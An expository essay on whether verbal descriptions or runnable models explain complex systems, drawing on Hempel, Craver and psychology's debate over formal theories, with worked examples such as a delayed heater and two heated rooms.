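# Whether a verbal description can explain a system, or only a model can

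## What descriptions, models and explanations are

A cardiologist tells a patient in a few sentences how the heart pumps blood, while a weather service simulates the atmosphere on a large computer. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a description in ordinary sentences can explain how such a complicated system works, or whether only a model can, meaning something that one can run or calculate. Psychologists and neuroscientists have had a version of the same argument about their own theories. The question also has practical importance for engineers who build artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, because they can inspect every number inside a network but mostly cannot say how it works.

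### A dripping tap

A dripping tap can be described roughly in words. Water gathers at the lip of the tap and hangs there, growing heavier, until the lip can no longer hold it and a drop breaks off. The water left behind springs back, and how it is moving at that moment affects how soon the next drop falls.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Models* describes a second, quantitative account. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, came to suspect that the time between drops does not vary at random, and that each interval influences the next. They treated the hanging water as a block on a spring that moves only up and down. When the spring stretches to a critical point, part of the block comes off, and how much comes off depends on the block's velocity at that moment. The researchers wrote this as equations for the block's position, velocity and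 mass, with a few constants. A computer can use these equations to simulate one drop after another indefinitely.

The third account can be made without thinking about water. Someone with a stopwatch records the time between drops, plots each interval against the one before it, and draws a smooth curve close to the points. If the last interval was 0.8 seconds, the curve gives an estimate of the next.

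The tap is the target, the system that somebody wants to explain. The first account is a verbal description. It consists of ordinary sentences and has no fixed rule for calculating what follows from them, so nobody can work out from the sentences alone whether the next drop will fall in half a second or a whole one. The block on its spring is a model, a representation with parts and rules that one can run or calculate to produce behaviour. This is a narrow sense of the word. Roman Frigg, in *Models and Theories*, spends several pages setting aside other uses, including the physicists' "standard model", which is a theory, and the phrase "it's just a model", which expresses doubt. The narrow sense suits this question because the dispute is about whether it matters that one can run a model.

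The fitted curve is also a model, since one can calculate with it. It is a phenomenal model, which means that it reproduces the target's behaviour but its parts need not correspond to parts of the target, and nothing in this curve stands for water. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver says that the modeller builds a function with an input for each of the target's inputs, an output for each of its outputs, and at least approximately the same relations between them. The function can take the form of a physical device, a computer program, a set of equations or a diagram of boxes and arrows. Craver calls the model phenomenally adequate if the match is close enough for the purpose at hand. That purpose may be modest, such as reproducing the behaviour at one setting of the tap, and the curve may be useless at other settings.

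The curve leaves out the mechanism, meaning the parts, activities and organisation that together produce the target's behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why organisation matters by contrasting a mantle clock with a heap of sand. Swapping two grains doesn't change the heap's mass, but the clock stops if its parts are swapped.

The block on the spring is partly a model of the tap's mechanism. A tap contains no spring, but surface tension pulls the water back somewhat as a spring would. Real drops are neither rigid nor confined to one line of movement. The simulated drips resembled the laboratory data in their overall pattern, which the encyclopedia entry counts as a small degree of confirmation. However, the philosopher Peter Smith has argued that one striking property of the model, an infinitely intricate structure in the set of states it settles into, comes from the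 simplified mathematics and has no counterpart in the water. So a model can represent some of a mechanism and also contain things that represent nothing. Phenomenal models are harder to distinguish from mechanistic ones in practice than in theory.

### Predicting and explaining

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* dates the modern discussion of explanation from an account on which explaining and predicting are almost the same activity. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly, then rises. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and makes more room for the mercury. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does.

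Hempel and Oppenheim sort the sentences of this account into two groups. Some state conditions that held at the time (there is a glass tube, mercury partly fills it, the water is hot). Others state general laws (how mercury and glass expand, how slowly glass conducts heat). Call the conditions C₁ to Cₖ, the laws L₁ to Lᵣ, and the sentence describing what happened E. An explanation is then an argument:

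C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ together with L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ; therefore E.

It has to meet four requirements. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must need them. The premises must be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation. And the premises must be true.

Everything in this scheme is a sentence, so Hempel thought that words can explain, but he set a demanding standard. A newspaper might explain that a car overturned because a tyre burst at speed. Hempel and Oppenheim consider this explanation incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information. On their view, the same argument is a prediction if given before the event and an explanation if given afterwards.

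Some arguments meet all four requirements and explain nothing. Wesley Salmon's history *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* collects the standard cases, the best known of which concerns a barometer. Suppose there is a strict law that a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply. From this law and a sharp drop, one can derive the storm. But the drop does not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. An intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what else changes, would show this. If someone jammed the barometer's needle, the storm would still arrive.

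Other cases depend on the direction of the derivation. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre flagpole on level ground casts a ten-metre shadow. One can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the shadow, but only the first derivation explains anything. Similarly, an astronomer can derive an eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon a week later, but those positions don't explain it. Sailors also knew the correlation between the moon and the tides long before Newton supplied the causal connection. By Hempel's standard they could already have explained the tides, which Salmon thinks they plainly could not.

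Ptolemy's astronomy is a larger example of prediction without explanation. It puts the earth at the centre and has the planets travel on circles whose centres travel on other circles. Astronomers could use it to predict where a planet would appear, but, as Craver observes, nobody now believes that it explains why the planets move. Ptolemy's premises are false, so Hempel's fourth requirement already excludes them. The case is therefore a weaker objection to Hempel than the barometer, but it does refute the simpler idea that whatever predicts accurately also explains.

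For a case without the falsehood, Craver offers Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits:

λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

Here λ is a wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). For n = 3, the formula gives about 6562, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The formula is accurate, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen emits at that wavelength.

Hempel could have dealt with the eclipse by requiring the conditions to come before the event, but Salmon reports that he considered this and declined. The requirement would not have helped with the barometer, because the needle falls before the storm. Other defenders tightened the rules on what counts as a law. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, argues that no tightening of this sort can work, because the difference between the barometer and the thermometer lies in what the sentences are about, not in the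 form of the argument. He mentions another example: men who take birth control pills do not get pregnant. That generalisation is true and supports flawless predictions, but the pills are not the reason the men do not get pregnant.

Craver admits that his reading of Hempel is somewhat uncharitable, since one can take the logical "must" in the argument to reflect a "must" in nature. But anyone who defends Hempel this way concedes that something outside the argument does the explaining.

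The cases so far show that prediction isn't enough for explanation. Whether explanation requires prediction is less settled. The philosopher Michael Scriven, again disagreeing with Hempel, argued that it doesn't, because evolutionary biology explains what has evolved although nobody could have predicted it.

### Understanding

Understanding is different again, because it happens in a person. Craver links it to the ability to answer questions about how a target would behave if conditions were different. The feeling of understanding is much easier to get. He imagines a lecturer who tells a class that nerve impulses come from black holes inside the cell. The students follow easily and repeat the account correctly in the exam. They have understood the lecture but have only an illusion of understanding nerve cells. Craver also imagines the opposite failure, a completely accurate lecture that confuses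 the whole class.

Hempel likewise wrote in 1966 that stories about fate or hidden powers may well satisfy the person who asked, but that this does not make them adequate for science. Judging whether verbal descriptions explain therefore requires care, because a fluent paragraph so reliably produces that feeling of satisfaction.

### What kind of thing an explanation is

Philosophers disagree about whether an accurate lecture that enlightens no one is an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" has several uses. Craver distinguishes four, with the nerve impulse as his example. A teacher explains the impulse to a class, a set of equations explains it, and an idea in somebody's head explains it. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane also explains the impulse, in the sense that it produces the impulse rather than describing it to anyone.

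Craver takes this last use as basic. On his ontic view, the explanation of a phenomenon is the set of causes and other structures in the world that are responsible for it. Texts, models and lectures convey explanatory information when they describe those structures correctly. The view goes back to, among others, Salmon, who wrote that explanations "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Craver's main argument is that we can't distinguish a good explanation from a phenomenal model, or from a model that merely predicts, without examining what the representation represents. He adds that scientists naturally talk this way, for example when they say they hope to discover the explanation of something.

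On the epistemic view, an explanation is a representation that someone can use to make sense of the target. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, whom Craver quotes as opponents, call explaining "essentially a cognitive activity" that involves representations of mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves. Wright and van Eck (2018) claim that the epistemic view is more or less the only defensible one left. Some defenders of the ontic view now make only the weaker claim that the facts constrain which explanations are good. Wright and van Eck answer that this concedes the debate, presumably because what meets or fails the constraint is then a representation. Their objection is fair, since "the storm has an explanation nobody knows" can be rephrased as "the storm has causes nobody knows" with little loss of meaning.

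Hempel's theory is hard to classify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* classes it as epistemic because it deals only with logical form, while Craver finds some passages in Hempel that support this reading and others that count against it.

Both sides can agree that the black-hole lecture explains nothing about nerves, but they disagree about whether an accurate account that nobody can follow is an explanation. Craver expects such cases. He cites work by Mary Hegarty and colleagues showing that people fail to understand even simple mechanisms once there are more than a handful of parts, and he concludes that we shouldn't tie explanation to what one person can hold in mind. On the epistemic view, an account that no one can use has not yet explained anything.

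The dispute leaves open whether words or models explain. Craver counts articles, cartoons, diagrams and lectures as explanatory texts alongside equations, so a sentence that conveys the right causes has as good a claim to be an explanation as a simulation does. One position is that only a model with the right structure explains, because its parts have to correspond to the parts of the mechanism, and that sentences only indicate such a model. Another is that words can explain by themselves, as they seem to with the thermometer, and that models are aids for working out the consequences. A third possibility is that some verbal accounts are themselves models, in which case the definitions given above for the tap separate the two too sharply.

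### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, or a numerical code for a passage of text. The calculation runs in stages called layers, each made up of many small units called neurons, which resemble brain cells only loosely. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. With incoming numbers 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.25, and a constant of 0.1, the neuron passes on 0.85. That number is the neuron's activation for that input, and a layer's activations are the whole list of numbers it computes. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over a very large number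 of examples until the outputs improve. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. A single neuron occasionally tracks a feature, but often the feature is a direction in the activations, which means a weighted mix of many neurons whose total goes up when the property is present.

Researchers can read every weight in a network they have built, record every activation, and change any of them to see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They can also predict the network's behaviour as accurately as anyone could want by running a copy of it. But a large network has billions of weights, and what one weight contributes depends on the others. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated properties. Nobody can tell from reading the weights which features the network represents,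 or which of its steps matter for a given answer. Years before networks of this size existed, Craver said that ideally complete descriptions of mechanisms would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings". On the ontic view, the explanation of a network's answer is already somewhere in the weights and activations, mixed in with much that is irrelevant to that answer, while on the epistemic view somebody still has to produce it.

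## Predicting a system's behaviour from words

Nobody can read a prediction straight off a verbal description. The reader has to settle what the vague words mean, supply the quantities that the writer left out, and then work out what follows, usually in the head. People do this so quickly that it feels like part of reading. (The reader need not be a person. Researchers now also ask language models, AI systems trained on text, to predict from short descriptions.)

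### A heater with a delay

Suppose someone describes a room's heating this way: "The heater pushes the room back towards its set temperature, with a delay." Suppose also, for simplicity, that the heater can cool the room. Will the room settle at the set temperature?

It is tempting to answer yes, because "pushes back towards" suggests that the room gets there. To check, write x(t) for the room's distance from the set temperature at step t, in degrees, with positive numbers for a room that is too warm. The unit works from a thermometer reading that is one step old, and it corrects in proportion to that reading:

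x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

The constant k is the strength of the correction. If k is 0.2 and the room was one degree too warm a step ago, the unit now lowers the temperature by 0.2 degrees. If k is 0.8 and the room has been one degree too warm for two successive steps, the next value is 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. The value after that is 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, or 0.6 degrees too cool, because the unit is still responding to the earlier one-degree error.

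| Step | k = 0.2 | k = 0.8 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.44 | −0.76 | −1.16 |
| 5 | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.91 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −1.01 |
| 9 | 0.09 | −0.15 | −2.55 |
| 10 | 0.06 | −0.38 | −1.34 |
| 11 | 0.05 | −0.26 | 1.72 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.33 |

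With the weak correction, the room drifts smoothly back. With k = 0.8 it overshoots in both directions, but the swings die out. With k = 1.2 the swings grow, and by step 12 the room is more than three degrees too warm. The sentence about the heater is true of all three rooms, because in each the unit pushes against the error it last measured, one step late.

A little algebra gives the boundaries between these cases. If each step multiplies x by a fixed number λ, the equation becomes λ² − λ + k = 0, so λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2. Up to k = 1/4, both values of λ are ordinary numbers between zero and one, and the room returns without swinging. Above 1/4, the formula contains the square root of a negative number, which in this type of equation means swings. Each step multiplies the size of the swings by √k, so they shrink if k is below 1 and grow if it is above. At k = 1 they repeat every six steps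 forever.

These boundaries are easy to state in words once somebody has found them, but rereading the original sentence would never reveal them. A slightly better sentence doesn't help much either. If the writer had said that the heater pushes "gently", the reader would still have to guess whether half a degree of correction for each degree of error counts as gentle. (It makes the room swing.)

### Vague terms and missing quantities

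Psychologists have argued about this problem in their own field for decades. They call a theory written in ordinary sentences a verbal theory and a model written in mathematics or computer code a formal theory. The argument has some urgency because, as Paul Meehl complained in 1978, theories in clinical and social psychology tend to fade away without anyone confirming or refuting them.

Whether a claim is possible can depend on what one vague word means. Hintzman (1990), in *Why are Formal Models Useful in Psychology?*, cites a textbook on learning that claimed men have more sexual partners than women do. He challenges readers to build a model in which this is true, with equal numbers of men and women and counting only heterosexual partners. He calls the claim mathematically impossible, which it is if "more" refers to the average, because every new partnership adds one to both the men's total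 and the women's.

But suppose there are ten men and ten women, and each man has had one partner, the same woman. Both groups average one partner per person, yet every man has had more partners than nine of the ten women. The claim that men have had more partners than women is therefore impossible if it refers to averages, as Hintzman assumes, but possible if it compares typical men and women. Trying to build the model exposes this ambiguity, which supports his argument, although he seems to have missed it himself.

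Missing quantities do more damage. In 1986 the psychologist David Clark proposed that panic attacks come from a vicious circle. Somebody notices a racing heart and takes it as a sign of a heart attack. The fear makes the heart race faster, which is more frightening still, and so on until the person panics. Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible hands and fine calipers*, turned this account into equations. Their equation for bodily arousal, in its simplest form, is:

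A(t+1) = A(t) + α(ν·T(t) − A(t))

A is arousal and T is perceived threat. The constant ν is how strongly threat drives arousal, and α is how fast arousal can change. With illustrative values of 0.2 for arousal, 0.5 for threat, 1 for ν and 0.1 for α, arousal at the next step is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.23. A similar equation gives the effect of arousal on threat.

Clark's text does not specify the shape of either effect. An effect can be linear, so that every extra bit of arousal adds the same amount of threat, or S-shaped, so that small amounts of arousal add almost no threat, larger amounts raise it steeply, and then the curve levels off. Two effects with two possible shapes each make four models. Robinaugh and colleagues ran all four under two conditions. In one, they suddenly raised the simulated person's arousal at minute 10, and in the other, they let it fluctuate slightly, as it does over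 an ordinary day.

When arousal and threat each had a linear effect on the other, the jolt left the simulated person moderately aroused and moderately frightened for the rest of the run, and ordinary fluctuations caused persistent, fairly severe oscillations. Neither result looked like a panic attack. When threat had a linear effect on arousal but arousal had an S-shaped effect on threat, the jolt caused a surge of both, which then subsided. Under ordinary fluctuations, this simulated person felt almost no threat for most of the day but had two sudden surges. Of the four models, only this one produced something that looked like panic.

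So Clark's words fit at least four different systems, and three of those don't produce panic attacks. His text alone therefore can't settle whether the vicious circle explains panic, though the result doesn't refute him, since the fourth system does produce attacks. The team also had to add a brake to all four models that brings arousal down once it is very high, because the passage they quote from Clark covers only how an attack builds up.

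Robinaugh and colleagues give a second case, about why romantic partners tend to resemble each other. On one theory, everyone pairs off with the most attractive person still available, and this makes partners similar even though nobody looks for similarity. To program the theory, somebody has to specify how people combine looks, intelligence and other traits into one level of attraction. People might count the traits that fall within an acceptable range, or they might measure the overall distance between a candidate and their ideal. Using simulations that Conroy-Beam and colleagues had developed, Robinaugh's team found that partners come to resemble each other if people measure the distance, but not if they count the traits.

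Careful readers can sometimes find such gaps without equations. Roth, Wilhelm and Pettit (2005), in *Are Current Theories of Panic Falsifiable?*, concluded that evidence can refute the vicious-circle theory only if its proponents specify which internal sensations are frightening. A sentence could also supply the missing shape by saying that small changes in heart rate don't frighten people, but that beyond some point fear rises steeply. Robinaugh and colleagues chose the S-shape for roughly this reason, but they needed the simulation to find out that the shape matters.

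### Working out the consequences

Now suppose the writer leaves nothing out: "At each step, the unit removes four-fifths of the error that it measured one step earlier." This sentence is as exact as the equation with k = 0.8. A reader who knows the starting temperatures could use it to calculate the whole middle column of the table, but most people would need paper after three or four steps because they have to remember two past values and replace both at every step.

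Robinaugh and colleagues invite their readers to try something similar with the panic model in which both effects are linear. They call this model prohibitively difficult to simulate mentally. That is their opinion rather than an experimental result, but anyone who tries the exercise with the heater is likely to agree.

Hintzman lists ten weaknesses of unaided reasoning, drawn from laboratory research, several of which bear directly on prediction. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and they have trouble replacing an old value with a new one. They fill in missing information from what they expect, often without noticing. In a long argument, they can use the same word in two senses and still think the argument is coherent. Pencil, paper and a computer reduce most of these problems. A program keeps track of the current values, and it usually won't run if a crucial quantity is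 missing.

The claim that theorists make the same mistakes with their own theories is partly an inference, which Hintzman supports with examples from his own work. As a graduate student, he wrote a simulation of learning and kept changing it to produce a particular result, but it repeatedly did something else. He also wrote a term paper proposing a new theory of visual illusions. His instructor was excited about it, and the paper had already received an A by the time they found that neither of them could make the theory work algebraically.

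Hintzman's better evidence comes from cases where many psychologists drew a conclusion from their data and somebody then built a model showing that it didn't follow. In one case, people see an event, and some of them later read an account that contradicts it. They might see a hammer and read about a screwdriver. When asked to choose between the two, the misled people pick the hammer less often than the others do. Psychologists widely concluded that the later information damages the original memory or blocks access to it. Hintzman reports that McCloskey and Zaragoza used numerical examples in 1985 to show that the same result can arise without either.

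Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 people in each group remember the hammer. In the group that read nothing misleading, the other 60 guess and half of them are right, which makes 70 correct answers. In the misled group, 20 of the other 60 remember the screwdriver from their reading and choose it. The remaining 40 guess and 20 of them are right, which makes 60 correct answers. The misled group gives ten fewer correct answers, although nobody's memory of the hammer has suffered. This counterexample proves only that the experiment can't decide whether later information leaves memories intact, but that is a strong result against an inference that many people found obvious.

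Guest and Martin give a much simpler example, from outside psychology, in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*. They ask whether two 12-inch pizzas are more food than one 18-inch pizza. The two smaller pizzas have a combined area of 2 × π × 6², or about 226 square inches, while the large one has an area of π × 9², or about 254. When somebody posted on Twitter that the large pizza is more food, many people were surprised, and one replied that two pizzas are more than one.

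Guest and Martin point out that nearly everybody learns the formula for the area of a circle at school. The pizza example shows that people can have the right model without running it, and that an intuitive answer can replace the calculation without anyone noticing. Reactions on Twitter are weak evidence about how scientists reason, though, and this error can be corrected in a minute with a pencil. Guest and Martin's larger claim, that psychology as a whole would explain more if its researchers wrote their theories as programs, is an argument that goes well beyond this example.

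### Whether two readers get the same theory

Readers fill the gaps in a text in their own ways, so two readers may come away with different theories and not know it. In *Computational models as aids to better reasoning in psychology*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2010) raise this concern and argue that scientists should worry about whether others can reproduce their theories, as they already do about their experiments, because people make errors both when they reason about theories and when they pass them on. A program conveys a theory more reliably, because anyone who runs it gets the behaviour that the theory's author got.

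One could test this directly by giving the same pages to a dozen psychologists and comparing the predictions they derive. The four panic models come close to such a test, except that a single team built all four on purpose. Guest and Martin have a less serious example that involves real readers. Someone on a bodybuilding forum asked whether it is safe to do a full-body workout every other day. Almost all of the 128 replies were about whether this means three and a half or four days a week. (Alternate days come to four sessions in one week and three in the next.)

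Hintzman quotes the memory researcher Michael Watkins, who complained sarcastically in 1990 that when somebody criticises a theory, it almost always turns out that the critic has misunderstood it, and the theory stands as before. If this is even partly accurate, either the critics read badly or the text never specified the theory precisely. Watkins wanted psychologists to give up theories about hidden processes such as memory traces, not to build more formal models. Hintzman replies that physics became powerful by deducing observations from hypotheses that nobody could check directly, such as Newton's law of gravitation, and that it needed mathematics to do so.

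### What formalising leaves unsolved

A modeller has to fill every gap before a model will run, even where nobody knows what belongs there. Hintzman admits that modellers often choose a linear relation because it makes the mathematics manageable. His own model of memory represents every item as a random string of 1s, −1s and 0s. He says he wouldn't be especially impressed if an experimenter proved that real memories aren't random strings, because he never meant that part seriously. Guest and Martin likewise concede that a modeller could have made each of their choices about pizza differently. Somebody who cares mostly about crust should compare circumferences, and then the two small pizzas have the greater total, about 75 inches to the large one's 57.

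An arbitrary assumption can lead researchers to reject a good theory. Hintzman gives the example of a memory test in which people recall half the words on any one attempt. If two attempts are independent, the standard formula gives the proportion recalled at least once as 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. But the formula assumes that every person has the same chance of recalling every word. If people always recall the word in half of the person-word combinations and never in the other half, average recall is still 0.5 on each attempt, but the proportion recalled at least once is also 0.5. An experimenter who finds 0.5 may reject the theory when the only mistake was an assumption of uniformity that nobody had thought about.

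A model can also fit the data without correctly explaining the system, as the curve fitted to the dripping tap does. Gordon Bower's 1961 model of how people learn pairs of words had a single adjustable number and fitted many results very precisely. But it assumed that people learn each pair all at once or not at all, an assumption Hintzman considers refuted.

Robinaugh and colleagues accept that a formal theory can be precisely wrong, but argue that this is better than being imprecise, because a clear failure shows where to go next. This is true of the panic model with two linear effects, which fails to produce the one thing it was supposed to explain. It is less true of the memory test, where we can't tell what caused the clear failure. They also endorse the slogan "Don't trust an explanation that you can't simulate," which they base on Hempel and Oppenheim's account. The slogan needs care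 because deducing something isn't enough to explain it, as the barometer example showed. A simulation that produces panic attacks has passed a test that the other three failed, but people may still panic for some other reason. The team sees part of this danger and recommends checking a model against more phenomena than the one its builders had in mind.

The most sustained criticism comes from the philosopher of psychology Freek Oude Maatman, in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it* (*Meta-Psychology*, 2025). He recommends models as an aid to thinking but denies that they fix what he sees as the problem with psychological theories, which is that experiments provide too little evidence about whether the theories are true. Many rival theories could have made the same successful prediction, and when a prediction fails, researchers can keep the theory by blaming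 the questionnaire, the sample or some unknown disturbance.

A precise prediction helps to rule out rival theories, since few of them will yield the same number. It doesn't stop researchers from explaining away a failed prediction, and Oude Maatman thinks it can make that problem worse. Testing a precise number requires a precise instrument, and to build one a psychologist must first know what it should measure. In his example, if stress is a bodily state, the level of the hormone cortisol measures it directly, but if stress is an experience, cortisol is an indirect measure at best. An equation with a variable for stress can be computed under either definition. The panic model has the same difficulty, since no instrument can measure an arousal of 0.50. Robinaugh and colleagues also want to formalise the assumptions about measurement. This would make the assumptions visible, as Oude Maatman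 says, but they could still be false.

He also argues that models aren't necessary, because a verbal theory can make risky predictions. A theorist can predict a whole pattern of increases and decreases across several conditions, which is much harder to get right by luck than a single increase. This is a good point, and he grants that a numerical prediction would rule out more possibilities. His other example, the prediction that DNA is a double helix, is less convincing. Watson and Crick found the structure by building a scale model from metal parts, with bond lengths and angles fixed by measurement, and "double helix" is a verbal summary of that model.

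Economics suggests that formalising everything doesn't protect a field from bad starting assumptions. *The Whys and Hows of Theory* contrasts cognitive science, where a formal model is optional, with economics, where researchers practically require one. Most economists also assume that individuals make coherent choices. When people don't, even flawless deduction from that assumption gives a wrong answer.

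Oude Maatman and Robinaugh's team disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Oude Maatman asks whether a model makes a theory testable, which depends on instruments and definitions. The team's strongest result concerns a question that comes first, whether the theory implies what its author says it implies. Oude Maatman's criticism does not weaken their case on that question.

### Careless wording and the limits of prose

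Many of the failures so far come from careless wording. Clark could have written that fear rises steeply beyond a certain point, and the textbook could have said which average it meant. *From Discovery to Justification* counts eleven theories in a two-volume work on small groups that are elaborate enough to predict precise effects, and ten that make only vague predictions. So theories can be precise even in such a soft subject, although the same article finds that this is rare. Some gaps exist because nobody has taken the measurements. Nobody has measured how arousal affects fear, for example, so any number given for it would be a guess, whether in a sentence or an equation.

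Researchers settle what a term refers to by defining it in words and deciding which instruments measure it. Formalising a theory can reveal that nobody has done this, but naming a variable "stress" doesn't make the term any less vague.

The difficulty of working out consequences is inherent in prose, because ordinary sentences don't include rules for deriving one state of a system from the last. Careful wording can solve this only by adding such a rule, as the sentence about removing four-fifths of the earlier error does. The description then becomes a model written in words, and using it requires calculation.

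How well words predict a system's behaviour depends on the system. Ordinary language is enough for Hempel and Oppenheim's thermometer, because a reader needs only an order of events and a comparison of sizes to see why the mercury dips and then rises. Darwin's case for natural selection also explained a great deal, though he made it almost entirely in prose. In the heater, by contrast, the effect of each correction causes another correction one step later. Whether the room temperature settles depends on whether k is above or below a particular value, and a reader told only that the heater "pushes back, with a delay" has no reason to suspect that such a value exists.

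## How a model embodies a process, and when that makes it an explanation

Arithmetic can show whether the room's temperature would settle without anyone building the heater with the delay, provided that the numbers change from step to step as the temperature would. The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik put this idea at the centre of *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He defined a model as a physical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates", meaning that it works as the process does in the respects that matter at the time. It need not look like the process. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, which combines rhythms as the sea does. A wire runs over a row of pulleys, each rising and falling in its own rhythm. The wire adds up the movements, and a pen draws the height of the tide at some port for months ahead.

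Craik left "relation-structure" rather vague. One can be exact about it, at least for targets that change in steps.

### Two warm rooms

Let u stand for the full state of the target at one step, and let F be the rule that takes the target to its next state. A modeller keeps track of less than the full state, so write h(u) for her summary of it. Her model is a rule G that turns one summary into the next. The model embodies the process if, for every state u that the target can be in,

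h(F(u)) = G(h(u))

On the left, the target takes its step and the modeller then summarises the result. On the right, she summarises first and then steps the model. If both routes always end in the same place, she can discard the details at the start and will never need them again. (Researchers now use conditions of this kind to test simplified models of neural networks.)

Take two neighbouring rooms that are warmer than the air outside, and let x and y be their excess heat in some unit. In each step, a room keeps half of its excess, passes three-tenths to the other room and loses the remaining fifth outdoors. With a prime for the value at the next step:

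x′ = 0.5x + 0.3y

y′ = 0.3x + 0.5y

We can now summarise the two rooms by their total, s = x + y. Adding the equations gives s′ = 0.8x + 0.8y = 0.8s. If the rooms start with 10 and 2 units of heat, they have 5.6 and 4.0 one step later, a total of 9.6, which is 0.8 × 12. The one-variable model embodies the process because heat that passes between the rooms doesn't change the total, and both rooms lose the same share of their heat outdoors.

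Suppose that somebody insulates the first room better, so that it keeps 0.6 of its excess instead of 0.5. Compare two states with the same total:

- From (10, 2), the next state is (6.6, 4.0), with a total of 10.6.
- From (2, 10), the next state is (4.2, 5.6), with a total of 9.8.

No rule that uses only the total can be right in both cases, because the same input, 12, would have to give 10.6 in one and 9.8 in the other. So the modeller has to know where the heat is.

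She could still compromise with the rule s′ = 0.85s. It gives 10.2, which is wrong by 0.4 in either case, but it soon becomes more accurate. By the third step, the total falls to about 0.86 of its previous value in the first case and 0.85 in the second, because exchanging heat brings the rooms to nearly fixed proportions. So a model can match its target approximately, or only for the states the target is usually in.

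She could instead choose the summary x + 0.847y, which shrinks to about 0.854 of its previous value at every step, wherever the heat is. From (10, 2) it goes from 11.69 to 9.99, and from (2, 10) it goes from 10.47 to 8.94. It satisfies the condition to within rounding, but it isn't the total heat or anything else one would naturally measure. A summary that assigns zero to every state satisfies the condition perfectly and is useless. The condition is therefore worth applying only after someone has decided what the summary should preserve.

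### Adding heat at step 3

The original rooms start with 12 units in total. Somebody who recorded the totals and fitted a curve to them would get s = 12·0.8ᵗ, where t is the number of steps. The curve and the rule s′ = 0.8s agree at every step, so nobody could tell them apart by passive observation. Then, at step 3, somebody briefly switches on a fan heater, which adds 5 units.

| Step | Total in the rooms | Rule | Curve |
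|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.68 | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| 3, before the heater | 6.14 | 6.14 | 6.14 |
| 3, after the heater | 11.14 | 11.14 | 6.14 |
| 4 | 8.92 | 8.92 | 4.92 |
| 5 | 7.13 | 7.13 | 3.93 |
| 6 | 5.71 | 5.71 | 3.15 |

After the interruption, one can put the new total into the rule and carry on. The curve cannot take the new total, because its only input is time. One could repair the curve by restarting it from 11.14, but the only reason to do so is the rule that the next total depends on the present one.

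The rule also has limits. If somebody opens a window in the first room, the 0.8 no longer holds, and nothing in the one-variable model gives the new figure. The two-room equations include the first room's loss, so a modeller can change it. If the window raises that loss from 0.2 to 0.4, then x′ = 0.3x + 0.3y, and the next total is 7.6 from (10, 2) but 9.2 from (2, 10). A modeller can only work out the effects of interventions on things that her model includes.

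### Kaplan and Craver's requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if it maps onto the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components.

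The two-room equations easily meet this requirement. The fitted curve fails the second half, since passing time doesn't cool a room. The one-variable rule is harder to judge. It seems to pass, because the total is a property of the pair of rooms and the 0.8 reflects a real loss of heat to the outside, but it has no variable for either room.

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, points out that it is unclear how much of a model has to map onto the system. She quotes David Kaplan, who says elsewhere that one variable is enough if it corresponds to one identifiable part and the model also captures one causal dependency. This requirement is very weak, but Kaplan adds that, among the models that meet it, the explanation gets better as the modeller includes more of the relevant detail. *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (Kaplan, 2011) applies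 the same standard to models of what the brain computes.

An equation doesn't include its causal interpretation, so somebody has to add which variable influences which. Craver gives the example of a pendulum. One can use the same equation to calculate its period from its length or its length from its period, but only the length is a cause.

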